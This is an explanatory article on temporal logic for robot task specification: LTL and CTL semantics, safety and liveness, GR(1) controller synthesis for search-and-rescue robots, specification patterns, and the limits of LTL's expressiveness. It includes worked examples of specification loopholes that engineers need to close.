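# Safety and liveness requirements for autonomous robots in temporal logic, and what LTL cannot express

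## What temporal logic says about a robot's behaviour

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how the truth of statements changes over time. It grew out of philosophers' tense logics, and Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, adapted it for proving that computer programs behave correctly. He was especially interested in programs that run without end, such as operating systems. The older test of correctness, that a program stops with the right answer, does not work for these programs because stopping is a fault. Pnueli counted robot-driving programs among the systems his method ought to cover, and roboticists now use temporal logic to specify tasks because it can describe the whole course of a task, not only its end. Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, gives the example of a robot that carries a book to a sofa. A description of the final state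 can require the robot to end up at the sofa, but it cannot require the robot to keep out of some region on the way.

A formula of linear temporal logic (LTL) is true or false of one course of events, whereas a formula of a branching-time logic, such as CTL or CTL*, is true or false of a situation, and its truth can depend on all the courses of events that might follow. The difference matters when an engineer wants a robot that could still get home, whether or not it actually goes.

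### A robot on a floor plan

*Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) uses the example of a robot that patrols some rooms, recharges between rounds and keeps off an epoxy floor. A smaller version with four places is enough to show how the logic works. Suppose the epoxy is still wet, so a robot that drives onto it gets stuck there.

| State | Atomic propositions true there | Possible next states |
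|---|---|---|
| charger | charger, wifi | charger, hall |
| hall | wifi | charger, kitchen, epoxy |
| kitchen | kitchen | kitchen, hall |
| epoxy | epoxy | epoxy |

This table is a transition system: a set of states, an initial state (the charger), a relation between each state and its possible successors, and a label for each state. The labels consist of atomic propositions, which are basic statements that are true or false in each state. These can describe more than location. For example, "There is a cup on the table" is an atomic proposition, and its truth may change because a person moved the cup. The relation also doesn't record what caused a step. The robot may go from the hall to the epoxy because its controller sent it there or because it skidded.

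A run is an infinite sequence of states that starts in the initial state and follows the arrows. For a task that finishes, the usual convention is to repeat the last state for ever.

The modeller decides what counts as one step. Tumova and colleagues add a position to the sequence only when the set of true propositions changes, and mention sampling at fixed intervals as a common alternative. In the table above, each arrow is one step. The choice of step affects any requirement that counts steps, because ten changes of region might take an hour, while ten samples a tenth of a second apart take about a second.

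### LTL on a single run

LTL builds its formulas from atomic propositions, the ordinary connectives "not" (¬) and "and" (∧), and two temporal operators, X (next) and U (until). "Or" (∨) and "if … then" (→) follow from the connectives in the usual way. The definition of truth goes position by position along a run:

- An atomic proposition holds at position i if the label of the i-th state contains it.
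- ¬φ holds at i if φ does not, and φ ∧ ψ holds at i if both parts do.
- X φ holds at i if φ holds at i + 1.
- φ U ψ holds at i if ψ holds at some position j ≥ i, and φ holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j.

F φ (eventually) is short for "true U φ", and G φ (always) is short for "¬F ¬φ". A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

In one possible run, the robot leaves the charger and then moves back and forth between the hall and the kitchen forever: charger, hall, kitchen, hall, kitchen, hall, and so on.

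| Formula | Meaning | True of this run? |
|---|---|---|
| G ¬epoxy | never on the wet floor | Yes |
| X kitchen | in the kitchen at the next step | No: position 1 is the hall |
| F kitchen | in the kitchen sooner or later | Yes, at position 2 |
| ¬epoxy U kitchen | reaches the kitchen, and keeps off the epoxy until then | Yes |
| charger U kitchen | on the charger right up to the moment it is in the kitchen | No: the hall comes between |
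| GF kitchen | in the kitchen again and again, without end | Yes |
| GF charger | back on the charger again and again | No |
| FG ¬charger | from some point on, off the charger for good | Yes, from position 1 |
| FG kitchen | from some point on, in the kitchen for good | No: it keeps leaving |

F charger is also true of this run, although the robot never goes back to charge, because the future in LTL includes the present and the robot starts on the charger. A specification that requires the robot to return has to use XF charger, or GF charger if it must keep returning.

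GF and FG are easy to mix up. GF φ means that φ holds infinitely often during a run, which suits patrolling. FG φ means that from some point on φ always holds, which suits settling into a state and staying there. GF φ fails on a run exactly when FG ¬φ holds.

Real specifications join several such formulas with ∧. In an example from Tumova and colleagues, a robot must keep surveying the kitchen, go to the meeting room right after each kitchen visit, keep recharging, stay in wifi range and avoid the epoxy. They print the last requirement as ¬G epoxy, which is a slip, since a robot satisfies that formula by being off the epoxy for a single step. The formula for "never on the epoxy" is G ¬epoxy.

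The length of LTL formulas can also cause trouble. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) repeats a well-known example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. This requirement is simple to state in English, but the LTL formula for it is notoriously unwieldy.

### The tree of possible futures

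A run is one way things might go. From most states of the floor plan there are many, and drawing them together gives a tree. Its first two levels from the hall are:

```
hall
├── charger
│   ├── charger ...
│   └── hall ...
├── kitchen
│   ├── kitchen ...
│   └── hall ...
└── epoxy
    └── epoxy ...
```

Each infinite branch, or path, is one possible continuation. Branching-time logics add two path quantifiers. The formula A φ is true in a state if φ holds on every path from that state, and E φ is true if φ holds on at least one. In the hall, EF kitchen is true because the robot can go straight to the kitchen. AF kitchen is false because the robot never gets there on the epoxy branch. Once the robot is on the epoxy, EF kitchen is false too.

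Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *"Sometimes" and "Not Never" Revisited*, define CTL* using two kinds of formula. State formulas are true or false of a state. They are the atomic propositions, Boolean combinations of state formulas, and A φ or E φ for any path formula φ. Path formulas are true or false of a path. They are the state formulas, evaluated at the path's first state, and anything built from path formulas with the Boolean connectives and X, U, F and G. CTL is the part of CTL* in which every temporal operator has its own quantifier directly in front. The CTL formula AG EF kitchen expresses a possibility property, that the robot can still get to the kitchen from any state it reaches. The formula E(GF kitchen ∧ GF charger), which is true if some path visits both places infinitely often, is in CTL* but does not fit CTL's grammar.

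LTL formulas contain no quantifiers, but engineers want to apply them to whole systems as well as single runs. By convention, a system satisfies an LTL formula if all its runs do, as if the formula began with an unwritten A ("for all runs"). A system can therefore fail both a formula and its negation. For example, the floor plan does not satisfy F kitchen, because the robot might sit on the charger for ever, or ¬F kitchen, because the robot might go to the kitchen.

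The position of the quantifier affects a formula's meaning, and it was central to an early dispute. Leslie Lamport had argued that linear time suits concurrent programs better than branching time. One reason he gave was that proofs often rely on the principle that something either happens eventually or never happens, which fails in branching time. Emerson and Halpern replied that he had mistranslated the principle. On the floor plan, AF kitchen ∨ AG ¬kitchen is false at the charger, because the robot can visit the kitchen but need not. But the principle means A(F kitchen ∨ G ¬kitchen), which is true at the charger and everywhere else.

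Rather than simply reverse his view, they thought linear time was generally adequate for checking an existing concurrent program, where what matters is what holds on all paths, and branching time was necessary for asserting that some alternative path exists. For robots, requirements of the second kind come up more often than one might expect from papers that use LTL.

### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists sort requirements on runs into safety and liveness properties. Lamport (1977) introduced these names in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. He was generalising two facts that people already proved about ordinary programs, that they never stop with a wrong answer and that they do stop. *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*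 (Lamport, 2024) describes safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do. Lamport defined safety precisely in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider (1985) did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness*.

For them a property is simply a set of infinite sequences of states, the ones that count as acceptable. Their two definitions are:

- P is a safety property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. In symbols, for every σ ∉ P there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ.
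- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that puts it in P. In symbols, for every finite α there is an infinite β with αβ ∈ P.

Every violation of a safety property happens at an identifiable point in the robot's behaviour, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo it. A liveness property can't be violated this way, because any finite beginning can be continued so that the property holds.

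The continuations in these definitions can be any sequences of states, including those the transition system rules out. F kitchen ("the robot eventually reaches the kitchen") is a liveness property even if the robot is stuck on the epoxy and will never get there, because any finite sequence of states can be followed on paper by a state in which the robot is in the kitchen. Knowing that a formula is a liveness property therefore doesn't show that a robot in a real building can still satisfy it.

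"Never collide", G ¬collision, is a safety property because the collision is the bad event and nothing afterwards can undo it. "Reach the goal", F goal, is a liveness property because a robot that has wandered for a million steps may still arrive at the next one. "Reach the goal within ten steps" is a safety property because once ten steps have passed without the goal, no continuation can satisfy the requirement. In LTL it is written goal ∨ X goal ∨ XX goal ∨ …, up to ten Xs. Alpern and Schneider comment in passing that a safety property can never require something to happen "sometime", but by their own definition this holds only for a "sometime" with no deadline.

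Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. The formula ¬epoxy U kitchen is not a safety property, because a robot that waits on the charger forever violates it, but there is no moment at which the violation happens. It is not a liveness property either, because if the robot drives onto the epoxy before reaching the kitchen, nothing it does later can satisfy the formula. The formula splits into a safety part (no epoxy before the kitchen) and a liveness part (the robot eventually reaches the kitchen).

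Alpern and Schneider proved that every linear-time property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof uses topology, but there is a short direct one. Given a property P, let C be the set of sequences whose every finite beginning extends to some member of P. C is a safety property, and it contains P. Let L be the union of P and all sequences outside C. The sequences in both C and L are then exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning extends to a member of L. If the beginning extends to a member of P, that member is in L. Otherwise, all its continuations lie outside C and are therefore in L.

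Separating safety from liveness requirements is useful partly because the two kinds need different proofs. To prove safety, one finds an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one finds a quantity that keeps shrinking and cannot shrink for ever, such as the number of moves left to the kitchen. The distinction also serves as a checklist for whether a specification includes both kinds. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, warn about specifications that consist only of prohibitions, because a system can meet them by doing nothing. For example, a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies G ¬epoxy. They also divide requirements more finely, by whether the good thing happens always, at least once, infinitely often, or continuously from some point on. For a simple proposition p, these classes correspond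 to the formulas G p, F p, GF p and FG p.

### What engineers call safety

In industry, "safety" has a broader meaning. Sogokon and colleagues point out that safety-critical requirements in practice include reaching a target set of states, various kinds of stability, strict deadlines and the absence of oscillation. By the definitions above, a requirement to reach a target with no time limit is a liveness property, even if people die when the system fails to meet it. One example is the requirement that a parachute open.

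One example is an oil drill whose bit may repeatedly stick and slip until the pipes are damaged. The drill must enter a steady range of speeds within some time T and remain there. Without the time limit, the requirement is FG steady, a liveness property. With the limit, the drill must be steady at every moment from T onwards, and any unsteady moment after T is a definite violation. The deadline therefore makes the requirement a safety property in the formal sense too, although the engineer's reason for caring about it stays the same.

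Some engineering uses of the word "safety" do not describe individual runs. Aviation standards often state acceptable risk as a rate, such as deaths per 100,000 flight hours. No single flight satisfies or violates a rate, so no LTL formula can express it. Car makers also distinguish functional safety, which concerns hazards from faulty hardware or software, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the vehicle's decisions are safe when everything works. Both categories can include safety and liveness requirements in the formal sense. When a robotics paper describes a controller as "safe", it is worth checking which sense is meant.

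### What engineers do with a formula

One use is model checking, in which a program decides whether every run of a model satisfies the formula. Pnueli already described how to do this for eventualities in finite systems. To check F kitchen on the floor plan, the program deletes the kitchen from the graph and looks for an infinite path from the charger in what is left. Staying on the charger forever is such a path, so the formula fails, and the engineer can see why from this counterexample.

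Sogokon and colleagues describe a larger application, in which Webster and colleagues checked a model of an unmanned aircraft against Britain's Rules of the Air. The rules run to about 15,000 words, and the team formalised three short passages, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. The result is only as reliable as the translation of those passages and the model's accuracy in representing the aircraft.

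A temporal logic formula can also be used to build a controller, which is called synthesis. Tumova and colleagues describe the standard method for a robot whose moves have predictable outcomes. A program translates the formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite machine that reads an infinite sequence and accepts it if it passes through states marked as accepting infinitely often. The program combines this machine with the transition system and searches the combined graph for a lasso, a path that leads into a cycle containing an accepting state. The robot's moves along the lasso form the controller. For GF kitchen ∧ GF charger ∧ G ¬epoxy, the controller cycles the robot through charger, hall, kitchen and hall for ever. In the worst case the automaton is exponentially larger than the formula, which is one reason roboticists often use GR(1), a restricted form of LTL that avoids building it.

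Checking determines whether every run satisfies the formula φ, written A φ. Synthesis for a robot that controls every move determines whether at least one run satisfies φ, written E φ. If the robot might skid from the hall onto the epoxy, it no longer controls every move, and synthesis becomes a game against the environment. The robot loses that game on this floor plan because every route to the kitchen passes through the hall. The specification is therefore not realizable, meaning that no controller can guarantee it.

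The remaining use is monitoring, which means evaluating the formula while the robot runs. Sogokon and colleagues note that signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL for continuous measurements and real time, began as a language for monitoring. STL can express, for instance, the requirement that a vehicle's distance from an obstacle never fall below a minimum. A monitor has only the finite beginning of a run, so what it can detect depends on whether the formula expresses safety or liveness. It can catch any violation of G ¬epoxy the moment it occurs, and it can settle "kitchen within ten steps" by the tenth step. It can confirm F kitchen when the robot arrives, but it can never declare a violation from the record alone. It can neither confirm GF kitchen nor declare it violated from the record alone, however long the robot runs.

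## Search robots that must stay safe, reach the goal or be rescued

A robot searching a building cannot follow a route fixed in advance, because what it should do next depends on what it finds. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reactive Mission and Motion Planning* (Kress-Gazit, Fainekos and Pappas, 2009) showed how to build controllers for such tasks from LTL formulas.

In their main example, a robot with a video camera moves among 12 connected regions and looks for someone called Nemo. It starts in region 1, 2 or 3 and searches regions 1, 3, 5 and 8. If it finds Nemo, it stays where it is and turns its camera on. If he disappears, it turns the camera off and resumes the search.

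### From the task to a formula

The formula uses 14 atomic propositions. The environment controls one of them, nemo, which is true when the robot's sensor detects Nemo. The robot controls the other 13: r1 to r12 for the region it is in, and camera.

| | Assumption about the environment | Guarantee by the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Start | ¬nemo | in region 1, 2 or 3, with the camera off |
| Steps | G((¬r1 ∧ ¬r3 ∧ ¬r5 ∧ ¬r8) → (X nemo ↔ nemo)) | moves only between neighbouring regions, such as G(r1 → (X r1 ∨ X r9)); G(X nemo → (same region ∧ X camera)); G(¬X nemo → ¬X camera) |
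| Goals | GF true | GF(r1 ∨ nemo) ∧ GF(r3 ∨ nemo) ∧ GF(r5 ∨ nemo) ∧ GF(r8 ∨ nemo) |

The whole specification is an implication: if everything in the assumption column holds, so does everything in the guarantee column. "Same region" is short for a formula that is true when each of r1 to r12 keeps its value at the next step.

Under the step assumption, the sensor reading cannot change while the robot is outside the four search regions. The robot starts with Nemo out of sight and has to stay put whenever it sees him, so it cannot see him anywhere else. The goal assumption, GF true, adds no constraint, so the controller has to work whether or not Nemo is in the building.

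Each goal guarantee requires the robot to keep visiting a region unless Nemo is in view, which is slightly weaker than the task as stated in words. If Nemo keeps appearing and disappearing in region 5, nemo is true infinitely often, so all four goal formulas hold even if the robot never looks in region 8 again. The formulas require a full search only if Nemo eventually disappears for good.

### GR(1) and the game against the environment

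Specifications with this three-row shape belong to GR(1) ("generalized reactivity (1)"). Start conditions contain no temporal operators. Step conditions have the form G B, where B refers only to current and next values. Step conditions in the assumption cannot restrict the robot's next values. Goals have the form GF B, where B refers only to current values. Kress-Gazit and colleagues reserve the name GR(1) for the implication between the two sets of goals, and treat the start and step conditions as the rules of a game.

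At each step of that game, the environment first picks a sensor reading that the step assumption allows. The robot sees the reading, then picks its next region and camera setting. The robot wins if its goals hold or if the environment's assumed goals fail. A synthesis algorithm checks whether the robot has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does. If such a strategy exists, the specification is realizable, and the algorithm turns the strategy into an automaton that controls the robot.

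For the Nemo task, each state of the automaton fixes a region and a camera setting, and the sensor reading determines the next state. In one run, the robot starts in region 3, finds Nemo in region 5, stops there and films him. When he vanishes, it resumes touring the four search regions. If he never appears, it tours them forever with the camera off. Other software steers the robot continuously from one region to the next.

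*Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) describes GR(1) as restricting the syntax of LTL to obtain synthesis in polynomial time, which leaves it less expressive than full LTL. Synthesis from full LTL can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The GR(1) algorithm takes time proportional to the cube of the number of states, although that number can itself grow exponentially with the number of propositions. On an ordinary desktop computer in 2009, synthesizing an automaton with a few hundred states took seconds, and one with 50,000 states took about an hour.

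GR(1) cannot express FG p, the requirement that p become true at some unknown moment and stay true, though it can require p to hold forever after a particular event. Kress-Gazit and colleagues did not consider this a serious limitation, since most specifications they encountered either fitted the GR(1) form or could be translated into it.

The guarantee holds only in environments that satisfy the assumptions. If the sensor reports Nemo in region 9, the automaton has no transition for that reading. If someone picks up the robot and puts it down in another region, the program stops with an error. The method also assumes that the sensors are never wrong.

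### When no controller exists

*Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) describes the outcome of synthesis as either a control strategy or evidence that none exists. A negative result is useful because it often exposes a mistake in the requirements.

Kress-Gazit and colleagues wrote conflicting rules when they specified a robot that herds dogs, cats and mice to separate meeting points in a workspace of 35 regions. One rule required the robot to start herding any cat it saw unless it was already herding a mouse. Another required it to start herding any dog it saw unless it was already herding a cat, and a third forbade herding a dog and a cat together. If a dog and a cat appear at once, no action satisfies all three. The algorithm produced no automaton until the team added an exception for dogs to the cat rule.

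Real rulebooks contain conflicts like this too. Singapore's driving handbooks advise drivers to leave a one-metre gap when they pass a parked vehicle, and forbid them to cross a solid double white line. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that a car may have to break one of these rules when it meets a badly parked vehicle beside such a line, unless the lane is wide enough. The car could obey both by stopping behind the parked vehicle forever, so the rules conflict only when the specification also requires progress.

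Sometimes a robot's requirements are consistent, but no controller can guarantee them without a further assumption. Wiltsche's *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* gives a small abstract example. A controller must answer every input x by eventually switching on y₁. It may switch on y₁ only if y₂ is already on, and it may switch on y₂ only while x is off. If x comes on at the start and never goes off, the controller can switch on neither y₂ nor y₁, so it cannot answer x. The specification becomes realizable under the assumption GF ¬x, which means that x is off infinitely often.

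### Finding victims and rescuing them

Wiltsche's thesis, written at ETH Zurich, is about teams of robots that search collapsed buildings. Trapped people cannot move, so each robot has a map of locations and has to find targets that stay where they are. The main requirement, stated for every location i, is:

G(target at i → F(some robot at i))

Wiltsche adds the assumption that a target leaves a location only when a robot is there, and presents it as necessary for realizability. Strictly, it is not necessary if the map lets robots travel between any two locations, because a robot that keeps visiting every location forever satisfies the formula whatever the targets do. Wiltsche gives this same patrol as a minimal specification for each robot. The assumption is still needed to give the formula its intended meaning, because without it a robot that arrives after the victim has gone counts as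 having responded.

Another version of the requirement is that whenever there is a target, eventually there is none: G(target → F ¬target). This describes the rescue itself instead of the robot's arrival, and the robot does not fully control the rescue. A controller can guarantee this requirement only if we assume something about what happens after a robot arrives, such as that the target is eventually safe.

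Neither requirement has GR(1) form, because G(p → F q) puts an F inside a G without the pattern GF. The standard translation adds a variable t that the controller maintains, which is true when no request is outstanding. Step conditions make t false when p occurs without q, keep it false until q occurs, and then make it true again. The goal GF t then requires the controller to eventually answer every request.

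In Wiltsche's simulations, a victim needed two robots, which a central dispatcher sent. The dispatcher's specification included the assumption that no target can rescue itself. The team of controllers worked, but synthesis for 20 locations and six robots took about 15 minutes on a laptop-class processor of the time, and the number of states grew with the square of the number of locations. Wiltsche concluded that specifications of this type would be impractical unless someone overcame that growth.

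### Goal or rescued

The searcher may need help too. An engineer might want the robot to stay safe, and either reach its goal or be rescued:

G safe ∧ F(goal ∨ rescued)

The definition of "safe" has to exclude getting stuck. If "safe" required staying off a wet epoxy floor, where a robot can get stuck, a robot that skidded onto the epoxy would violate G safe at once, and no later rescue could undo the violation.

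Reaching the goal and being rescued satisfy the formula equally, so a robot that drives into a ditch and has to be rescued on every mission satisfies it as fully as one that always reaches the goal.

Another weakness appears in synthesis. The robot decides where to drive, but other people decide whether to send help. In the game, the environment can withhold help forever, and against that opponent the robot has to reach the goal unaided. The words "or rescued" give the controller no extra room unless the specification assumes that help comes:

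G(stuck → F rescued) → (G safe ∧ F(goal ∨ rescued))

This assumption creates a loophole. Suppose the floor plan with the charger, hall, kitchen and epoxy also has a door between the hall and the kitchen, which other people open and shut. The robot's goal is the kitchen. It can wait in the hall, and a person can free it from the epoxy and carry it back to the charger. No controller can guarantee that the robot reaches the kitchen, because the people may keep the door shut forever.

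The specification is still realizable. The controller drives the robot from the charger to the hall, then deliberately gets it stuck on the epoxy, where it waits. If help comes, F(goal ∨ rescued) is true, so the specification is satisfied. If help never comes, the assumption is false, which also satisfies the specification because it is an implication.

The simplest repair forbids getting stuck:

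G safe ∧ G ¬stuck ∧ F goal

This specification works for a robot that controls all its moves. If the hall floor is slippery, the environment can push the robot onto the epoxy, and the specification becomes unrealizable. The specification also leaves no role for the rescuers.

A more useful repair separates accidents from choices. Let skid be a proposition that the environment controls, true when the robot has just slid from the hall onto the epoxy against its commands. The guarantee can then count a rescue only if it follows an accident:

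G safe ∧ (F goal ∨ F(skid ∧ F rescued))

Deliberately driving onto the epoxy now gains the robot nothing, because no skid has happened. Waiting in the hall for an accident does not help either, since the environment may never cause one. If the door can stay shut forever, the specification is unrealizable, and the engineer learns that the robot needs another assumption. GF open, which means that the door keeps opening, is enough, because the robot can wait in the hall until it does.

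Under this guarantee, one rescued skid ends the mission, and the robot may sit on its charger afterwards. If it should go back to work, rescue belongs only in the assumption:

G safe ∧ G(hall → X(epoxy → skid)) ∧ (F goal ∨ GF skid)

The middle part means that the robot goes from the hall onto the epoxy only by skidding. The last part means that it reaches the goal unless it skids infinitely often, which is equivalent to FG ¬skid → F goal. Requiring F goal alone would be too strong, because the environment could always keep the robot from the goal by making it skid on every attempt.

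This version also fits GR(1). A variable called done, which becomes true at the goal and stays true, turns the last part into GF(done ∨ skid). Since rescue is the only way off the epoxy, the assumption G(stuck → F rescued) amounts to GF ¬stuck. However, Kress-Gazit and colleagues note that a robot also wins the game if it prevents the environment from reaching its assumed goals. Controllers that make their own assumptions fail are a known hazard. For example, a robot that could switch off the beacon its rescuers rely on might win by doing so.

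A run either satisfies an LTL formula or violates it, so none of the repairs makes a run with one rescue better than a run with twenty. An engineer who wants few rescues has to set a limit or add a cost function outside the formula.

### What roboticists ask for

The requirements so far are examples that researchers chose or that a textbook might use. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (Menghi, Tsigkanos and colleagues, 2019) draws on a broader set of 245 requirements in ordinary language, extracted from 306 papers on robot movement published at four major robotics venues between 2013 and 2017. Two of the researchers labelled the requirements with keywords such as "patrol", merged labels that posed the same problem, such as "visit" and "reach", and dropped those that only named an action, such as "balance".

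The resulting catalogue has 22 patterns: ten for movement, six for avoidance and six for triggers, which tie an action to an event. Each comes with a template formula. Filled in for a robot in an office building, some of them look like this:

| Pattern | Example | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | go to the kitchen and the office, in any order | F kitchen ∧ F office |
| Ordered visit | go to the kitchen, then the office, and not to the office first | F(kitchen ∧ F office) ∧ (¬office U kitchen) |
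| Patrolling | keep visiting both | GF kitchen ∧ GF office |
| Global avoidance | never enter the store room | G ¬store |
| Future avoidance | after an alarm, never enter the lift | G(alarm → G ¬lift) |
| Instantaneous reaction | film whenever in the office | G(office → camera) |
| Delayed reaction | after a call, eventually go to the office | G(call → F office) |
| Wait | stay on the charger until a call comes | charger U call |

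Wiltsche's main requirement is a delayed reaction. A catalogue might help with requirements such as the ordered visit. An expert asked to specify "the kitchen and then the office" might well write only F(kitchen ∧ F office), which also allows a robot to visit the office, then the kitchen, then the office again.

To test the catalogue, the team collected 436 further requirements from two tools for building robot controllers, Spectra and LTLMoP. They judged that the patterns could express 370 of these, about 85%. Two team members read each requirement separately, and the results say as much about English as about the patterns:

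| Result | Requirements |
|---|---|
| At least one reader found it inexpressible | 66 |
| At least one reader found it ambiguous | 102 |
| Neither found it ambiguous, but they chose different patterns | 156 |
| Both chose the same patterns | 112 |

The two readers agreed on the meaning of only about a quarter of the requirements, although both knew the catalogue well. Among the requirements they could label, instantaneous reactions were the most common, with 127 occurrences. Visits and global avoidance, the usual textbook examples, occurred 25 times each.

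The team also checked 1,251 specifications already written as formulas, and reported that the patterns covered 1,154 of them, or 92%. That figure is generous, partly because the team extended the catalogue to fit these specifications. Of the 1,216 specifications from Spectra, the original patterns matched 424 directly. Another 442 matched variants of the trigger patterns that the team added during the evaluation, and 127 were statements about the starting state that contain no temporal operator.

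To check the formulas, the team also described each pattern as a regular expression for infinite sequences, and a program confirmed that each expression matched the pattern's LTL formula. Tests on 12 random floor plans found no errors either. In later trials, designed with the companies BOSCH and PAL Robotics, real robots carried out missions built from the patterns. The scenarios Menghi and colleagues list include a robot that checks supermarket shelves and one that fetches coffee in a university building.

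All the patterns lie within GR(1), and each has an equivalent in CTL with the quantifier A in front of every temporal operator. They constrain every run, so none of them requires that the robot still be able to do something. The absence of such requirements is only weak evidence that roboticists have no use for them, because the test material came largely from tools that build controllers from LTL, whose users had little reason to write anything LTL could not express.

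### Every second step

Some of the avoidance patterns limit how often a robot visits a place, for instance to at most three times. LTL can express any such fixed limit by nesting its operators, but it cannot express a requirement that the number of visits be odd or even.

Suppose a robot exploring a tunnel must drop a marker at every second step, at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and may drop markers at other steps as it pleases. Let p mean that the robot drops a marker. This requirement concerns a single run, and it is even a safety property, since the first missing marker at an even step is a definite violation. The obvious formula is:

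p ∧ G(p → XX p)

The formula is too strong. Suppose the robot drops markers at all the even steps and one extra marker at step 3. The requirement allows this, but under the formula the robot must then also drop markers at steps 5, 7, 9 and every later odd step.

No cleverer formula exists. *Temporalized logics and automata for time granularity* credits Wolper (1983) with the result that LTL cannot express "p holds at every even point". A short argument shows why. Let wₖ be the run in which the robot drops a marker at every step except step k. The run wₖ meets the requirement exactly when k is odd. But any LTL formula that contains n Xs has the same truth value on all runs wₖ with k > n, as one can check by building the formula up from its parts:

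- p is true at the start of every wₖ with k > 0, and the connectives "not" and "and" cannot introduce a difference where there was none.
- X φ holds on wₖ exactly when φ holds on wₖ₋₁, because removing the first step of wₖ leaves wₖ₋₁. The formula φ has one X fewer, so the claim for φ carries over.
- φ U ψ holds on wₖ exactly when ψ holds there, or φ holds there and φ U ψ holds on wₖ₋₁. For k > n, the truth values of φ and ψ no longer change with k. If ψ is true, the until-formula is always true. If both are false, it is always false. If only φ is true, it has the same value on wₖ as on wₖ₋₁ whenever k − 1 > n, so it never changes either.

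A formula with n Xs therefore cannot tell wₙ₊₁ from wₙ₊₂, although one of these runs meets the requirement and the other violates it.

Several logics repair the gap while still judging one run at a time. Quantified propositional temporal logic (QPTL) adds quantifiers over propositions to LTL. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) uses it for a closely related property, that a proposition eventually holds at an odd position, which LTL cannot express either. For the markers, the QPTL formula is:

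∃q (q ∧ G(q ↔ X ¬q) ∧ G(q → p))

The formula is true if q can be made true or false at each step so that it starts true, alternates, and is true only when the robot drops a marker. The first two conditions force q to be true at exactly the even steps. Wolper's own solution was to extend temporal logic with operators defined by grammars. Linear dynamic logic achieves the same by putting regular expressions inside temporal operators. The regular expressions that Menghi and colleagues used to check their patterns could also express the requirement, as "a marker, then anything" repeated forever.

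This gap is linked to a controller's memory. *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* proves that LTL can express every positional property that a finite automaton can recognise. A property is positional if, in any game where a player can force it, the player can do so by looking only at the current state. A two-state automaton can recognise the marker property but LTL cannot express it, so the property is not positional, and in some games the robot has to remember whether the current step is odd or even.

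In practice, an engineer can supply that memory without switching to another logic by making q an extra variable that the robot controls. The part of the QPTL formula inside the brackets is then an ordinary LTL formula in GR(1) form.

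## A robot that must always be able to reach a given room

Sogokon and colleagues use the example of a robot that moves between neighbouring cells on one floor of a building. LTL can require the robot to visit several cells, including one called D, but it cannot express the requirement that it is always possible for the robot to reach D. In CTL, that requirement is:

AG EF atD

This has the same form as AG EF kitchen on the floor plan, and means that from every state the robot can reach, at least one run leads to D. Sogokon and colleagues call this a reset property. The name fits when the target is the robot's starting state, because the robot can then always start again. Farzan (2020) writes that version as AG EF start in *Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*. An engineer might want the same property for a repair bay, which the robot need not visit but should always be able to reach.

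### Reaching D and being able to reach D

The LTL formulas F atD and GF atD do not express the requirement that the robot must always be able to reach the room. In each of these four small systems, the robot starts in the corridor.

| System | Possible steps | F atD | GF atD | AG EF atD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open door | corridor → corridor or D; D → corridor | No | No | Yes |
| Locked door | corridor → corridor | No | No | No |
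| One-way trip | corridor → D; D → storeroom; storeroom → storeroom | Yes | No | No |
| Shuttle | corridor → D; D → corridor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With the open door, the robot may stay in the corridor forever, so the system satisfies neither LTL formula. But the robot can always enter D, which is all AG EF atD requires. On the one-way trip, the robot is certain to reach D but then ends up in a storeroom from which it can never return.

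Any system that satisfies GF atD also satisfies AG EF atD. If every run visits D infinitely often, every state the robot can reach lies on a run that visits D later. An engineer could therefore specify GF atD to guarantee that D stays reachable, but the robot would then have to keep visiting D even when it has nothing to do there.

### Why no LTL formula expresses it

The proof needs only the first two systems. Suppose some LTL formula φ were true of exactly the systems that satisfy AG EF atD.

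1. The open-door system satisfies AG EF atD, so all its runs satisfy φ.
2. The locked-door system has a single run, in which the robot stays in the corridor forever. This is also a run of the open-door system, so it satisfies φ.
3. Every run of the locked-door system therefore satisfies φ, which means that the system satisfies φ.
4. But the locked-door system does not satisfy AG EF atD, because the robot cannot reach D. So there is no such φ.

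Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, used this argument to show that linear time cannot express the simpler formula EF p. Emerson and Halpern objected that no transition system could generate the sets of runs in his proof. They repeated the argument with a two-state system and the smaller system left after deleting one state.

The same argument applies to any logic that evaluates runs one at a time and requires all of them to pass. This includes QPTL, which is stronger than LTL and can express "a marker at every second step", which LTL cannot. Under any such logic, removing runs from a system can never turn a pass into a failure. But locking a door removes runs, and it can make AG EF atD false by making D unreachable.

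Even checking LTL formulas on every run may not determine whether the robot can always reach the room, because these formulas depend only on the labels of the states. Suppose the door in the open-door system can jam while the robot is in the corridor. The model then has a second corridor state, with the same label as the first, that the robot cannot leave. This adds no new sequence of labels, since the robot could already stay in the corridor forever. The two systems therefore satisfy exactly the same LTL formulas, but only the one whose door never jams satisfies AG EF atD.

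Farzan illustrates the point with two drinks machines. After a customer pays, the first machine reaches a state from which it may dispense either soda or beer. The second blocks one drink at random and then dispenses the other. Both produce the same sequences of payments and drinks, so no LTL formula distinguishes them.

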